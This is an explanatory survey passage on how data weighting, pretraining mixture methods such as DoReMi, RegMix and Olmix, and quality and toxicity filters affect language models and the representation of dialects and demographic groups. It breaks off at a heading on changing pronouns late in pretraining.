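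Idrissi and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI is different because its shortcut is mild. Few of the sentences contain a negation, so the model has to learn other clues anyway, and equalizing the groups does more harm than good. The amount of lost data can't be the whole explanation, because discarding keeps about 4% of MultiNLI's training examples (9,100 of 206,000) but only about 3% of CelebA's, and it still works well on CelebA.

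Their results also fit the maximum-margin theory. When they compared only models with a weak penalty and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for balanced sampling and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for discarding data. They recommend trying discarding first, partly for this reason and partly because it is about seven times faster than group DRO. This advice is sensible for a benchmark but harder to follow for a language model, which would also have learned grammar, facts and much else from the discarded text.

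The choice of training settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Ordinary training scored 85.5% on the worst Waterbirds group in this study, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had reported 63.7%, probably because Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. When they selected by average accuracy instead, ordinary training lost 15.6 points and group DRO lost 14.9. So a developer with only a few group labels should use them in the held-out data, where they seem to help most.

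### From classifiers to BERT

*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) applied this approach to stereotypes in BERT and related models, which learn by filling in masked words. Given "The doctor presented [blank] research at the conference", these models tend to prefer "his" to "her". Gandhi and colleagues define a perfectly unbiased model as one that prefers neither. Because pretraining is expensive, they leave it alone and change the loss used in fine-tuning.

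The groups in this work are kinds of sentence, such as those with gendered words (the gender group) or those that mention a faith (the religion group). Some of the earlier DRO variants it builds on keep only the largest losses in each group, then train on the group where those losses are highest on average. Another uses a small additional network to sort the sentences into groups. RobustDebias combines these ideas and gives the sorting network information about demographic groups, so the developer doesn't need a list of biased words for each kind of stereotype. Gandhi and colleagues report that it reduced bias for every demographic they tested, with little effect on the models' performance, and that it did better than ordinary fine-tuning, other forms of DRO and existing debiasing methods.

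There is no obvious reason for weighting whole groups to help here, because giving sentences about gender more weight than sentences about religion doesn't change the balance of "his" and "her" within the gender group. Selecting the largest losses is a more plausible cause. If a model gives "his" a probability of 80% and "her" 20%, a sentence where the answer is "his" has a loss of 0.22 and one where it is "her" has a loss of 1.61. Keeping the sentences with the largest losses therefore keeps those that go against the stereotype. It also keeps misspellings, odd names and anything else that is hard to predict, so the method may be less precise than a list of words.

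Gandhi and colleagues' formula for ordinary group DRO weights each group's loss by its share of the batch, which gives the average loss over the batch. If their code does the same, their comparison with group DRO is a second comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. They also tested only models that fill in blanks, so the results may not carry over to models that write text.

### What carries over to language models

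None of these experiments tested whether weights fade when a large language model is pretrained, but the classifier results suggest that they should mostly persist, because pretraining text cannot be separated the way photographs of cats and dogs can. The nurse opening has more than one continuation, so extreme confidence would raise the model's loss, and the weights determine which probability is best. This resembles the case in which Xu and colleagues proved that weights determine the solution, although their proof covers only linear models.

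A long context, by contrast, such as a particular passage of 500 tokens, will rarely occur twice with different continuations, so a large enough network could memorize what comes next, just as Byrd and Lipton's network memorized wrong labels. The main obstacle is that the model sees most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, so the weights should still affect what it learns. The mixtures that Belenki and colleagues compared did differ in perplexity, which fits this expectation, though a change of mixture also changes which texts the model sees at all.

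In pretraining, the most likely exception is a small class with a large sampling weight. If a source of 50 million tokens had a sampling weight of 0.1 in a run of 200 billion tokens, the model would see the whole source 400 times. It would probably memorize much of the source long before the end of the run, and increasing the source's weight further might have very little effect.

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples for many epochs is even more like the experiments in which the weights lost their effect. But BERT is normally fine-tuned for only three or four epochs, which end well before the effect fades. Weights on fine-tuning data should therefore work in a run of the usual length and have less effect if the developer trains for longer. When training is long, deleting the unwanted examples is likely to be more reliable than giving them a low weight.

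## Choosing the mixture for pretraining (2019–2026)

Developers of language models adopted data weights to get a better model from the same amount of computation. Bias was at most a minor consideration, although changing the mixture also changes whose text the model learns from.

### GPT-3's mixture

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) gives the training mixture for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It combined filtered web pages from Common Crawl, pages linked from Reddit (WebText2), two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues deliberately sampled the datasets they considered higher-quality more often than in proportion to their size, and accepted a small amount of overfitting as a result.

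| Dataset | Tokens | Share of all tokens | Sampling weight | Epochs | Weight of one token (Common Crawl = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 | 1 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 | 7.7 |

The last column divides each dataset's epochs by Common Crawl's. A Wikipedia token counted 7.7 times as much as a Common Crawl token. The rounded token counts and sampling weights give a slightly lower ratio of 6.8. (For WebText2, the same check gives 3.5 epochs, and rounding cannot explain the difference from the published 2.9.)

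WebText2 and Wikipedia supplied about 4% of the tokens available for GPT-3 but 25% of those used in training. Stanford's CS324 course on language models cites a 2016 survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29, as well as estimates that only 8.8–15% of Wikipedia's editors are women. Reddit users chose the pages in WebText2 but mostly did not write them, so their demographics are only loosely linked to the model's outputs. Still, the decision to favor sources judged higher in quality gave young men more influence over GPT-3's training data.

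Nobody knows how much this changed GPT-3's answers, because finding out would require a second training run with different data weights. Training cost so much that Brown and colleagues did not retrain the model even after finding a bug in the step that removes test questions from the training data.

DeepMind used a similar approach for its 2022 model Chinchilla. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists 3.4 epochs for Wikipedia and 0.21 for news, so a Wikipedia token appeared in training about 16 times as often, on average, as a token from a news article.

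### Temperature sampling for languages

Developers of multilingual models have far more text in some languages than in others. Sampling in proportion to size would leave the smaller languages with almost nothing, and equal sampling would repeat their text hundreds of times. Temperature sampling is a compromise. If n_i is the amount of text in language i, its sampling weight is

p_i = n_i^α / Σ_j n_j^α

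The weights are proportional to size when α is 1 and equal when α is 0. The temperature is 1/α, and the same formula adjusts token probabilities when a model generates text.

Suppose one language has 1,000 times as much text as another. If they are sampled in proportion to size, the smaller one gets 0.1% of the training. With α at 0.3, the ratio between them shrinks to 1,000^0.3, or about 7.9, so the smaller language gets 1/8.9, or 11%. The table shows other values of α, along with the repetition in a run of 100 billion tokens when the languages have 100 billion and 0.1 billion tokens. The model names come from the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026).

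| α | Models that used it | Smaller language's share | Passes over its text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (proportional to size) | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | mBERT, mBART | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.5 | VECO | 3.1% | 31 |
| 0.3 | XLM-R, mT5 | 11% | 112 |
| 0 | (equal shares) | 50% | 500 |

A low α requires repeating text from the smaller languages. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that up to four passes over the same text do almost no harm, but the value of each further pass declines. If every pass were worth 90% of the one before, 112 passes would teach the model about as much as 10 passes' worth of new text. Some developers therefore use UniMax, which samples languages equally but caps the number of repeats. With a cap of four passes, the smaller language in this example would get only 0.4% of the training. Developers can also lower α in stages, from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3 in the case of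 mmBERT, which gives the smaller languages more of their weight late in training.

Chen, Miao and colleagues point out that one sampling temperature rarely suits every language. A temperature that helps a language with a moderate amount of text can cause severe overfitting in a language with very little.

### XDoGE and the smaller languages of Iberia

Temperature sampling weights each language only by its amount of text, not by how much it helps a model learn the others. Lacunza, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025), in *XDoGE*, tried to account for this in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan, Galician and Basque. Their corpus had about 333 billion tokens of English but only 0.2 billion of Galician, 0.04% of the total.

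XDoGE extends an earlier method called DoGE. It trains a small proxy model on 12 classes of text, one from Wikipedia and one from the wider web for each language. At every step it computes the gradient g_i for each class and multiplies it with the sum of all the gradients:

W_i = g_i · Σ_j g_j

This product is large when a training step on class i would also lower the loss on the other classes. XDoGE then multiplies the weight of each class by exp(ηW_i/μ), where η and μ control how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Finally, it adds up the weights within each language and uses the totals to train the larger model.

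The main addition to DoGE is a minimum weight of 2% per class. Without it, the weights of some classes fell to nearly zero early on and could not recover, because the proxy model was hardly trained on those classes again. Basque, which is unrelated to the other five languages, received 43–50% of the weight in the three larger proxy models. With the minimum, every language received between 14% and 22%, close to the equal share of 17%.

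The results for smaller languages were mixed. In models with 500 million parameters trained from scratch, XDoGE raised average accuracy from 40.7% with equal weights to 41.0%. Accuracy in Galician rose by half a point, but perplexity on Galician text got worse, from 29.4 to 32.1, and accuracy in Basque fell by about a point. These runs repeated the Galician text up to 450 times. The models with equal weights repeated it about as often, so this experiment is little help in judging whether Galician's share should have been raised from 0.04%.

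A better test is the continued pretraining of a model with 7 billion parameters, where the baseline used the natural proportions of the text. XDoGE raised accuracy from 53.4% to 54.8% in Catalan and from 41.0% to 41.4% in Basque, but accuracy fell from 34.6% to 34.3% in Galician and by one point in English. Galician had the least text, and a much larger sampling weight did not improve its result. The model may have already learned most of what it could from the available Galician text, so the extra weight only added repetition.

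Lacunza and colleagues think that changing the sampling weights alone is unlikely to improve every language at once. They note that the proxy models train too briefly to see all the data, so they may not capture the effects of scarcity and repetition.

### DoReMi

Google DeepMind and Stanford researchers automated the choice of mixture for sources such as books, code and web pages. Their method, described by Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, borrows the update rule of group DRO. It works as follows:

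1. Train a small reference model on a starting mixture, such as one in proportion to size.
2. Begin training a proxy model of the same size, drawing equally from every source.
3. For each token in a batch, subtract the reference model's loss from the proxy's. Count negative results as zero, and average the rest for each source. This is the source's excess loss.
4. Multiply each source's weight by the exponential of its excess loss, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. Mix in a tiny equal share so that no weight reaches zero.
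5. Update the proxy model, multiplying each source's loss by its new weight, and return to step 3.
6. At the end, average the weights over all the steps. Discard both small models and use the averages as the sampling weights for the full-sized model.

Using the excess loss keeps the method from upweighting text that is simply hard to predict. Suppose the proxy has a loss of 3.1 on source A and 2.0 on source B, while the reference model has 3.0 and 1.5. Ordinary group DRO would favour A because its loss is higher. The excess losses are 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, so one update from equal weights gives A 40% and B 60%. The reference model's losses suggest that the proxy has more left to learn from B.

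Xie and colleagues tested this on the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources. They used two 280-million-parameter models to choose the weights for an 8-billion-parameter model, which added 8% to the computation. The large model's accuracy on test questions was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the Pile's default weights. It matched that model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

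General web pages rose from 11% of the mixture to 61%, and YouTube subtitles from 0.4% to 5%. Full-text biomedical papers fell from 11% to 0.5%, and court opinions and other legal text from 4% to 0.4%. Perplexity improved on all 22 sources, even those whose share fell. Xie and colleagues suggest that the easiest and the most random kinds of text need few examples, and that training on the sources in between also improves predictions on the others.

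The weights DoReMi chose also depended on the size of the proxy model. With a proxy of 1 billion parameters, DoReMi gave the largest increase in weight to OpenWebText2, the Pile's collection of pages linked from Reddit. On every source, the resulting model still outperformed one trained with the default weights. Two runs of the same method can therefore both improve performance, even if the text given more weight in one run comes from different people than in the other.

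### RegMix and Olmix

In *REGMIX*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replaced the single proxy with many very small ones. They trained 512 models of 1 million parameters, each on a different random mixture of 17 sources from the Pile. They then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a model's loss on held-out web pages from the weights of its mixture. The formula can score a million untried mixtures in under ten seconds, and they trained the large model on the average of the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss.

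RegMix relies on the best mixture for a tiny model also being the best for a large one. Liu and colleagues tested this on 64 models with 1 billion parameters each and found a rank correlation of 0.97 between predicted and actual loss. RegMix matched or beat DoReMi with about a tenth of the computation. Loss on general web pages tracked benchmark results more closely than loss on Wikipedia did, which is some evidence against giving Wikipedia extra weight, as GPT-3's mixture did.

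The Allen Institute for AI developed Olmix to choose the pretraining mixture for OLMo 3. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that proxy models with 1 million parameters were less reliable than Liu and colleagues had reported for RegMix. Their results had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those of a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with about 0.89 or more for proxies with at least 15 million parameters. However, RegMix predicted the loss on one body of web text, whereas Olmix predicted average performance on 52 tasks in maths, code and commonsense questions.

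For each of those tasks, Olmix measures the loss on the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. It fits a separate curve for each task, adapted from earlier work in which the loss is

L(w) = c + a exp(Σ_j t_j w_j)

where w_j is the sampling weight of class j. A negative t_j means that more of class j lowers the loss on that task. Olmix then finds the weights with the lowest predicted average loss across all 52 tasks, subject to a limit on how often the run may repeat each class. RegMix has no such limit.

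Olmix can also keep most of an old mixture when developers add or revise a dataset. In a test with five such changes, the resulting model did 11.6% better on the tasks than one trained on datasets weighted by size. This approach needed 74% fewer proxy runs than recomputing the whole mixture after each change.

### What the optimizers measure

Some newer methods change the mixture while the main model is training. *TiKMiX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at ByteDance that periodically estimates how much each class of text would help with each of several validation tasks, then chooses the weights for the next stage. The method's objective includes a term that favors even gains across tasks, but the tasks do not stand for groups of people.

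| Method | What it tries to improve |
|---|---|
| XDoGE | Total loss over 12 combinations of language and source |
| DoReMi | The largest excess loss among the sources |
| RegMix | Loss on held-out web pages |
| Olmix | Average loss on the answers to 52 tasks |
| TiKMiX | Total gain on validation tasks, evenness of the gains, and diversity of the data |

None of these objectives includes a measure of stereotypes or political slant. XDoGE comes closest to addressing bias, because its classes include languages and a language with a high loss adds to the total. The benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used to check the finished RegMix models do not cover bias either. (One is called RACE, but it tests reading comprehension.)

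Researchers seem to normally choose mixtures without measuring how a model portrays people. Chen, Miao and colleagues divide the signals that guide mixtures into those based on loss and those based on benchmark results, such as accuracy, scores on tasks with a few worked examples, and estimates of how useful the data are. Wu lists the usual measures for pretraining data as perplexity, validation loss, accuracy, speed, stability and data efficiency, and mentions harmlessness only for the later alignment stage. Wu also says that reweighting can improve fairness, citing UniMax and DoGE. But UniMax evens out the amount of text per language, and DoGE gives more weight to text that helps the model learn other text, so neither measures how a model portrays people.

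Mathematically, RegMix and TiKMiX could both take bias into account. RegMix can predict any number that a developer measures on the small models, and the influence formula in TiKMiX works for any quantity that depends smoothly on the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues mention systemic bias as an example of behaviour that comes from groups of related texts, but they apply the formula to performance.

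In practice, bias scores from small models are noisy. A model with 1 million parameters may understand too little language to show a meaningful preference on a stereotype test. Yahia and colleagues found that scores on such tests also vary with the random seed alone. A regression on hundreds of models can average out some of this noise, but the developer would first have to show that bias in the small models predicts bias in the large one.

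### How a better mixture can change whose views a model repeats

A well-fitted model's predictions are a weighted average over its data classes. An optimizer that moves weight from one class to another therefore moves the model's answers toward the second class, including in ways the objective does not measure.

The nurse example shows how small the effect on the objective can be. Suppose that 86% of the validation sentences continue with "she", and that a new mixture lowers the model's probability of "she" from 86% to 80%. The average loss on that one word rises from 0.405 to 0.417. If such a word occurs once in 100,000 tokens, the overall loss rises by about one ten-millionth, far too little to affect the choice of mixture. The optimizer would make this change, or an equal one in the other direction, for a trivial gain elsewhere.

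The validation text also matters, because it reflects the people who wrote it. RegMix searches for the mixture that best predicts a sample of web pages, so it favours sources written like those pages. Olmix gives weight to a topic such as religion only if it helps the model answer questions about maths, code or common sense. If all the tests are in English, Galician text is useful only insofar as it improves the model's English. Chen, Miao and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative validation set can mislead the optimization, though their concern is that the resulting mixture will work poorly elsewhere.

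DoReMi's mixture for the Pile has much less text by scientists and lawyers and much more from the general web. This probably affects how the model writes about medicine, crime or women. Xie and colleagues did not test for that, and the direction of the effect is hard to guess from the source names alone. Retraining experiments have since measured how some changes in training data affect stereotypes.

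Several mixtures may perform about equally well, in which case a developer who measures their bias can choose the least biased one without giving up much performance. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven weighting methods on small models trained on seven kinds of text. Average accuracy ranged only from 35.4% to 37.9%, and RegMix scored 0.3 points higher than equal weights. Perplexity varied more, from 3.1 for the best method to 4.5 for the worst.

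### The case that better coverage reduces bias

Xie and colleagues argue that DoReMi can make models fairer because, like group DRO, it targets the worst-served group instead of the average. Their results on the Pile support this, since DoReMi reduced perplexity on the worst-served source from 5.5 to 4.3. A developer who cares about unequal service might reasonably prefer DoReMi to a hand-picked mixture that improves the model only for the majority.

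This argument is good when the classes match the people who are poorly served, as languages often do, but the Pile's sources don't match them. Text by speakers of African-American English, for instance, is scattered across web pages, subtitles and forums, so DoReMi can raise the weight of web pages without adding much of it. Xie and colleagues suggest using finer classes, but warn that the method could then put all its weight on a small set of the worst examples.

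Using excess loss can also shift weight away from text that the reference model learned poorly. Suppose the reference model saw very little text in some dialect and has a loss of 3.0 on it, compared with 2.0 on standard English. If the proxy model's losses are 3.05 and 2.2, the excess is 0.05 for the dialect and 0.2 for standard English, so DoReMi shifts weight toward standard English. The method treats the dialect as hard to predict, but the reference model's loss may be high because it had too little of the dialect to learn from.

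Better coverage of a class of data also does little to reduce stereotypes and slant, because a model with a lower loss on that class reproduces it more faithfully, including any prejudice in it.

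## Filters that give some groups' text a weight of zero (2020–2026)

Mixture optimizers distribute weight among the texts that remain after filtering. Filters have usually discarded much of what the developer collected, and a discarded document has a weight of zero in every mixture. Filters make more mistakes on some people's writing than on others'.

### Blocklists and classifiers

A blocklist is a list of banned words, and a program deletes any document that contains one. The best-known case is C4, the web corpus on which Google trained its T5 model. Its makers started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, kept pages that a detector identified as English, dropped very short pages, and then applied a public list of "bad" words. The list began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

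The rule deletes any document that contains even one banned word, so long documents are more likely to be deleted. In C4, it removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained.

A quality classifier gives each document a score instead. Developers typically build one as follows:

1. Collect positive examples, meaning text that they regard as good.
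2. Draw negative examples at random from the web.
3. Train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart.
4. Score every document in the corpus.
5. Keep the documents above a cut-off and discard the rest.

The score therefore measures resemblance to the positive examples. For GPT-3 these were Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. For DCLM-fastText, a popular newer filter, they are synthetic answers to instructions and top-rated posts from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that the classifier can also learn irrelevant differences between the two sets, such as document length. A toxicity classifier is similar, but it learns from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and the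 developer discards text that scores high.

### How unequal errors change a group's share

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents, 2,000 of them in a minority dialect, and 5% of the documents in each dialect are abusive. A toxicity filter removes 80% of the abusive documents in each dialect. It also mistakenly removes 20% of the harmless documents in the minority dialect and 3% of those in the majority dialect.

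| | Minority dialect | Majority dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Documents before filtering | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Abusive documents removed | 80 | 3,920 |
| Harmless documents removed | 380 | 2,793 |
| Documents left | 1,540 | 91,287 |
| Removal rate | 23% | 6.9% |

The minority dialect's share falls from 2% to 1.66%. If r_A and r_B are the removal rates of two groups, the filter has given group A a relative weight of (1 − r_A)/(1 − r_B), which is 0.83 here. Someone who looked only at overall figures would miss this, because abusive documents fall from 5% of the corpus to 1.1% and the filter wrongly removes only 3.3% of all harmless documents. Relative weights multiply when filters follow one another, so three filters with these removal rates would leave the dialect with 1.14% of the corpus.

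A strict cut-off can magnify the effect of a small difference in scores. Suppose quality scores follow a bell curve in each dialect, but the minority dialect's average is half a standard deviation lower. If the cut-off keeps half of the majority's documents, it keeps 31% of the minority's, for a relative weight of 0.62. If it keeps a tenth of the majority's, it keeps only 3.7% of the minority's, and the relative weight drops to 0.37.

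### What C4's blocklist removed

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. They sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

Among the identity terms checked, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear in deleted documents. In a sample of 50 deleted documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", 22% and 36%, respectively, were not offensive or not sexual. Most documents in this small sample were therefore the kind the list targets, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

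Dodge and colleagues compared dialects using a classifier that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets, their locations and census data. The last column of the table gives the relative weights calculated from the removal rates.

| Dialect label | Documents removed | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 1 |
| Other | 7.2% | 0.99 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.72 |
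| African-American English | 42% | 0.62 |

However, these labels are unreliable. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African-American English judge 1,054 texts that the same classifier had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated 50–60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% is therefore partly a rate for spam and song lyrics, and the rate for people writing in their own dialect could be higher or lower. Deas and colleagues did find, with a separate tool, that all 17 grammatical features they tracked became rarer after the blocklist was applied.

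### Detoxification and minority dialects

Toxicity classifiers take context into account better than word lists do, but they inherit the judgements of the people who labelled their training data. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied the consequences by trying four ways of making GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, less toxic. One fine-tuned it on harmless comments, two steered its predictions as it generated text, and the fourth generated ten continuations and returned the least toxic. All four relied on labelled comments from online forums.

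Xu and colleagues then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. One steering method multiplied it by 2.1 for tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities. They also had versions of the same tweets in African-American English, which keeps differences of topic out of the comparison. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on these versions. As they turned up the strength of the other steering method, the ratio rose to almost 400. (At that method's default strength, perplexity was close to infinite, so the extreme ratios come from a method that badly damages the model's predictions.)

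Crowdworkers rated the output of all four methods as less toxic than GPT-2's. But the continuations were worse when the prompt was in African-American English, and they strayed from the topic more often.

Xu and colleagues blame the labels, because raters who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse and a lot of real abuse mentions minorities. A classifier can therefore learn to treat the dialect or mentions of minorities as signs of toxicity. Xu and colleagues did not filter any pretraining data, but the toxicity filter for Dolma, OLMo's corpus, learned from similar labelled comments and may well make the same mistakes.

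### Whose writing scores as high quality

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description. They trained it on 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, and an equal amount of random web text. It distinguished the two with 92% accuracy on new documents. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, which they could match to census data.

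Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each factor had a modest effect when the others were held constant. Doubling local home values added one percentage point to a school's average score, as did a 14-point increase in the urban share of the population. With the published coefficients combined, a large school in an entirely urban county with 60% college graduates would score about 13 points higher than a school with an eighth as many students in an entirely rural county with 20% college graduates and a quarter of the home values. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

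Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and first- or second-person pronouns lowered the score by 5 points. Some of the gap between schools may therefore come from the students' choice of topic. Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with other measures of quality. They found no difference in scores between reliable and unreliable news sites, and the scores of essays from an English-language exam varied far more with the question than with the examiners' grade.

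Gururangan and colleagues measured scores for articles in school newspapers, which are an unusual kind of text, so their results don't show how many articles GPT-3's developers would have discarded.

### Tests of newer filters

Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web documents labelled as African-American and White-aligned English. Thirteen gave the African-American texts lower scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a positive example, so a filter's reference text poorly predicts which dialect will score higher.

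FineWeb-Edu contains only the pages from the FineWeb corpus that a classifier scored as educational. Deas and colleagues labelled about 0.03% of FineWeb's documents as African-American English, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, a thirtyfold drop. This may be partly because few people write lessons in the dialect. The choice of sources matters too, since only 0.11% of C4 got the label even without the blocklist.

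Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, studied mentions of real people instead of dialects. They found about 128,000 mentions in each of five samples of Common Crawl, looked up each person's gender and origin, and applied seven filters. C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A quality classifier with Reddit-linked pages as positive examples removed 33% of the mentions of Western women and 45% of those of Western men. Pornographic actors were the largest group among the Western women removed by the blocklists and toxicity classifiers, so some of the gap from C4's blocklist is the filter working as intended.

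Quality filters may also be a problem for queer slang. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested whether how well a model trained on Dolma predicted slang terms was related to the scores Dolma's filters gave to examples of those terms. The model did worse on terms with low quality scores, while toxicity scores made no significant difference. This is only a correlation, and unusual spelling could both lower a quality score and make a word hard to predict.

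The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that quality filters often systematically exclude communities and topics. Developers still rely on these filters, and some apply stricter ones late in training. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small model whose web text had to score above 2.75 out of 5 for educational value in the first stage of training and above 3.2 in the second. Audits cover only public filters, and Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most recent technical reports do not release their models' filters.

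### What filtering achieves

Toxicity filters reduce toxic output. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that discarding just the most toxic 0.9% of the Pile lowered a model's score for toxic continuations of toxic prompts from 88.9 to 85.6. The model also became slightly worse at recognizing toxicity. In a study by Deas and colleagues, annotators found inappropriate and stereotyped texts less often in the corpus filtered with C4's blocklist, although they rarely agreed on which texts were stereotyped.

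Quality filters are a poor substitute for toxicity filters. In the same 2023 experiments, they increased toxic output. Stranisci and Hardmeier's results suggest why. Their filter based on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, so harmful sentences became about a quarter more common in what was left. The developers of the open model Apertus, as *Apertus* (2025) explains, skipped toxicity filtering for two educational datasets because they considered them filtered already. That may be safe for educational text, but it needs checking. (Toxic output is also a different measure from the stereotype score, which other retraining experiments have tested.)

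### Keeping some toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should judge a filter by how the model behaves after post-training. They trained one-billion-parameter OLMo models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and varied the share of added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, from 0% to 25% of the data. They kept the amount of C4 constant and trained each version twice.

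The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose, but they also became easier to detoxify. Li and colleagues mainly detoxified them by finding directions in the model's internal activity that distinguish toxic from harmless text, then pushing the activity away from the toxic side as the model generated text. With this steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. The table gives toxicity out of 100 on prompts about demographic groups, with the model's loss on ordinary web text in brackets.

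| Treatment | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 (2.68) | 37.6 (2.71) |
| Training on preference data | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

Weak steering was the most useful because it more than halved toxicity while barely raising the loss. Strong steering made the model's predictions much worse. The 4chan text did very little to improve the results of supervised fine-tuning.

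Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those concepts. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with 4chan data.

These models are small, and Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right share of toxic text for their own models. Anyone who used the base model without detoxifying it would also get more abusive output. The experiment also doesn't show that keeping toxic text helps the groups whose writing filters remove. C4 had already been filtered with a blocklist, and adding 4chan posts doesn't restore the medical pages or African-American English that the blocklist removed.

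### What to compute before adopting a filter

A developer can run a filter on a sample without deleting anything, compute the removal rate for each dialect, topic and community, and derive the relative weights from those rates. The calculation should use the real cut-off, because average scores understate the effect of a strict cut-off. It should also include every filter in the chain and count tokens as well as documents.

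Estimating the removal rate for a rare group requires a larger sample. In 100,000 random documents from C4 without the blocklist, only about 110 would have the African-American English label, which gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points on a removal rate of 42%. Because such labels are often wrong, people who know the dialect also need to read some of the removed documents and estimate how many were harmless. Pairs of texts with the same content in two dialects, like those Xu and colleagues used, can separate the effect of dialect from that of topic.

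If a filter removes too much harmless text from a group, the developer can drop the filter or use a different cut-off for that group. Raising the sampling weight of the group's documents that pass the filter is less effective. A factor of 1.6 would restore the share that African-American English lost to C4's blocklist, but only by repeating documents that contain none of the banned words.

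## Retraining on altered data to test what moves stereotypes (2018–2026)

Researchers test how training data affects a model's portrayal of people by altering the data, repeating the training with everything else unchanged, and comparing the two models. Some change which texts are included, while others edit the words within them. These experiments are needed because measuring what a filter removes shows only whose text the model will be trained on less, not how it will then portray people.

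### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit usually swaps gendered words such as "he" and "she". *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced counterfactual data augmentation, which keeps each original sentence and adds a copy with the gender reversed. In the nurse example, 86 of every 100 openings continue with "she" and 14 with "he". Adding the swapped copies gives 100 sentences with each pronoun, so a well-fitted model would give each pronoun a probability of 50%.

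No weighting of the two sources could bring "she" below 70%. Source weights change how much each class counts in the weighted average, while edits to the data change what each class predicts. After augmentation, A and B both predict "she" at 50%, so any mixture of them does too.

The 2018 work measured bias by making the same kind of swap used in augmentation and checking how much the model's output changed. Augmentation should therefore remove bias on that measure almost by definition, so tests that other people wrote are better evidence.

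Swapping gendered words is fairly easy in English, though "her" can become either "his" or "him". It is harder in languages where articles, adjectives and other words agree with a person's gender, since one swap can require several more. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a 2019 method by Zmigrod and colleagues that changes the inflections throughout a sentence. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) describes a rougher approach for translation data, which swaps the gender in the English sentence and then uses a translation program to produce the sentence in the other language.

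### Changing pronouns late in pretraining

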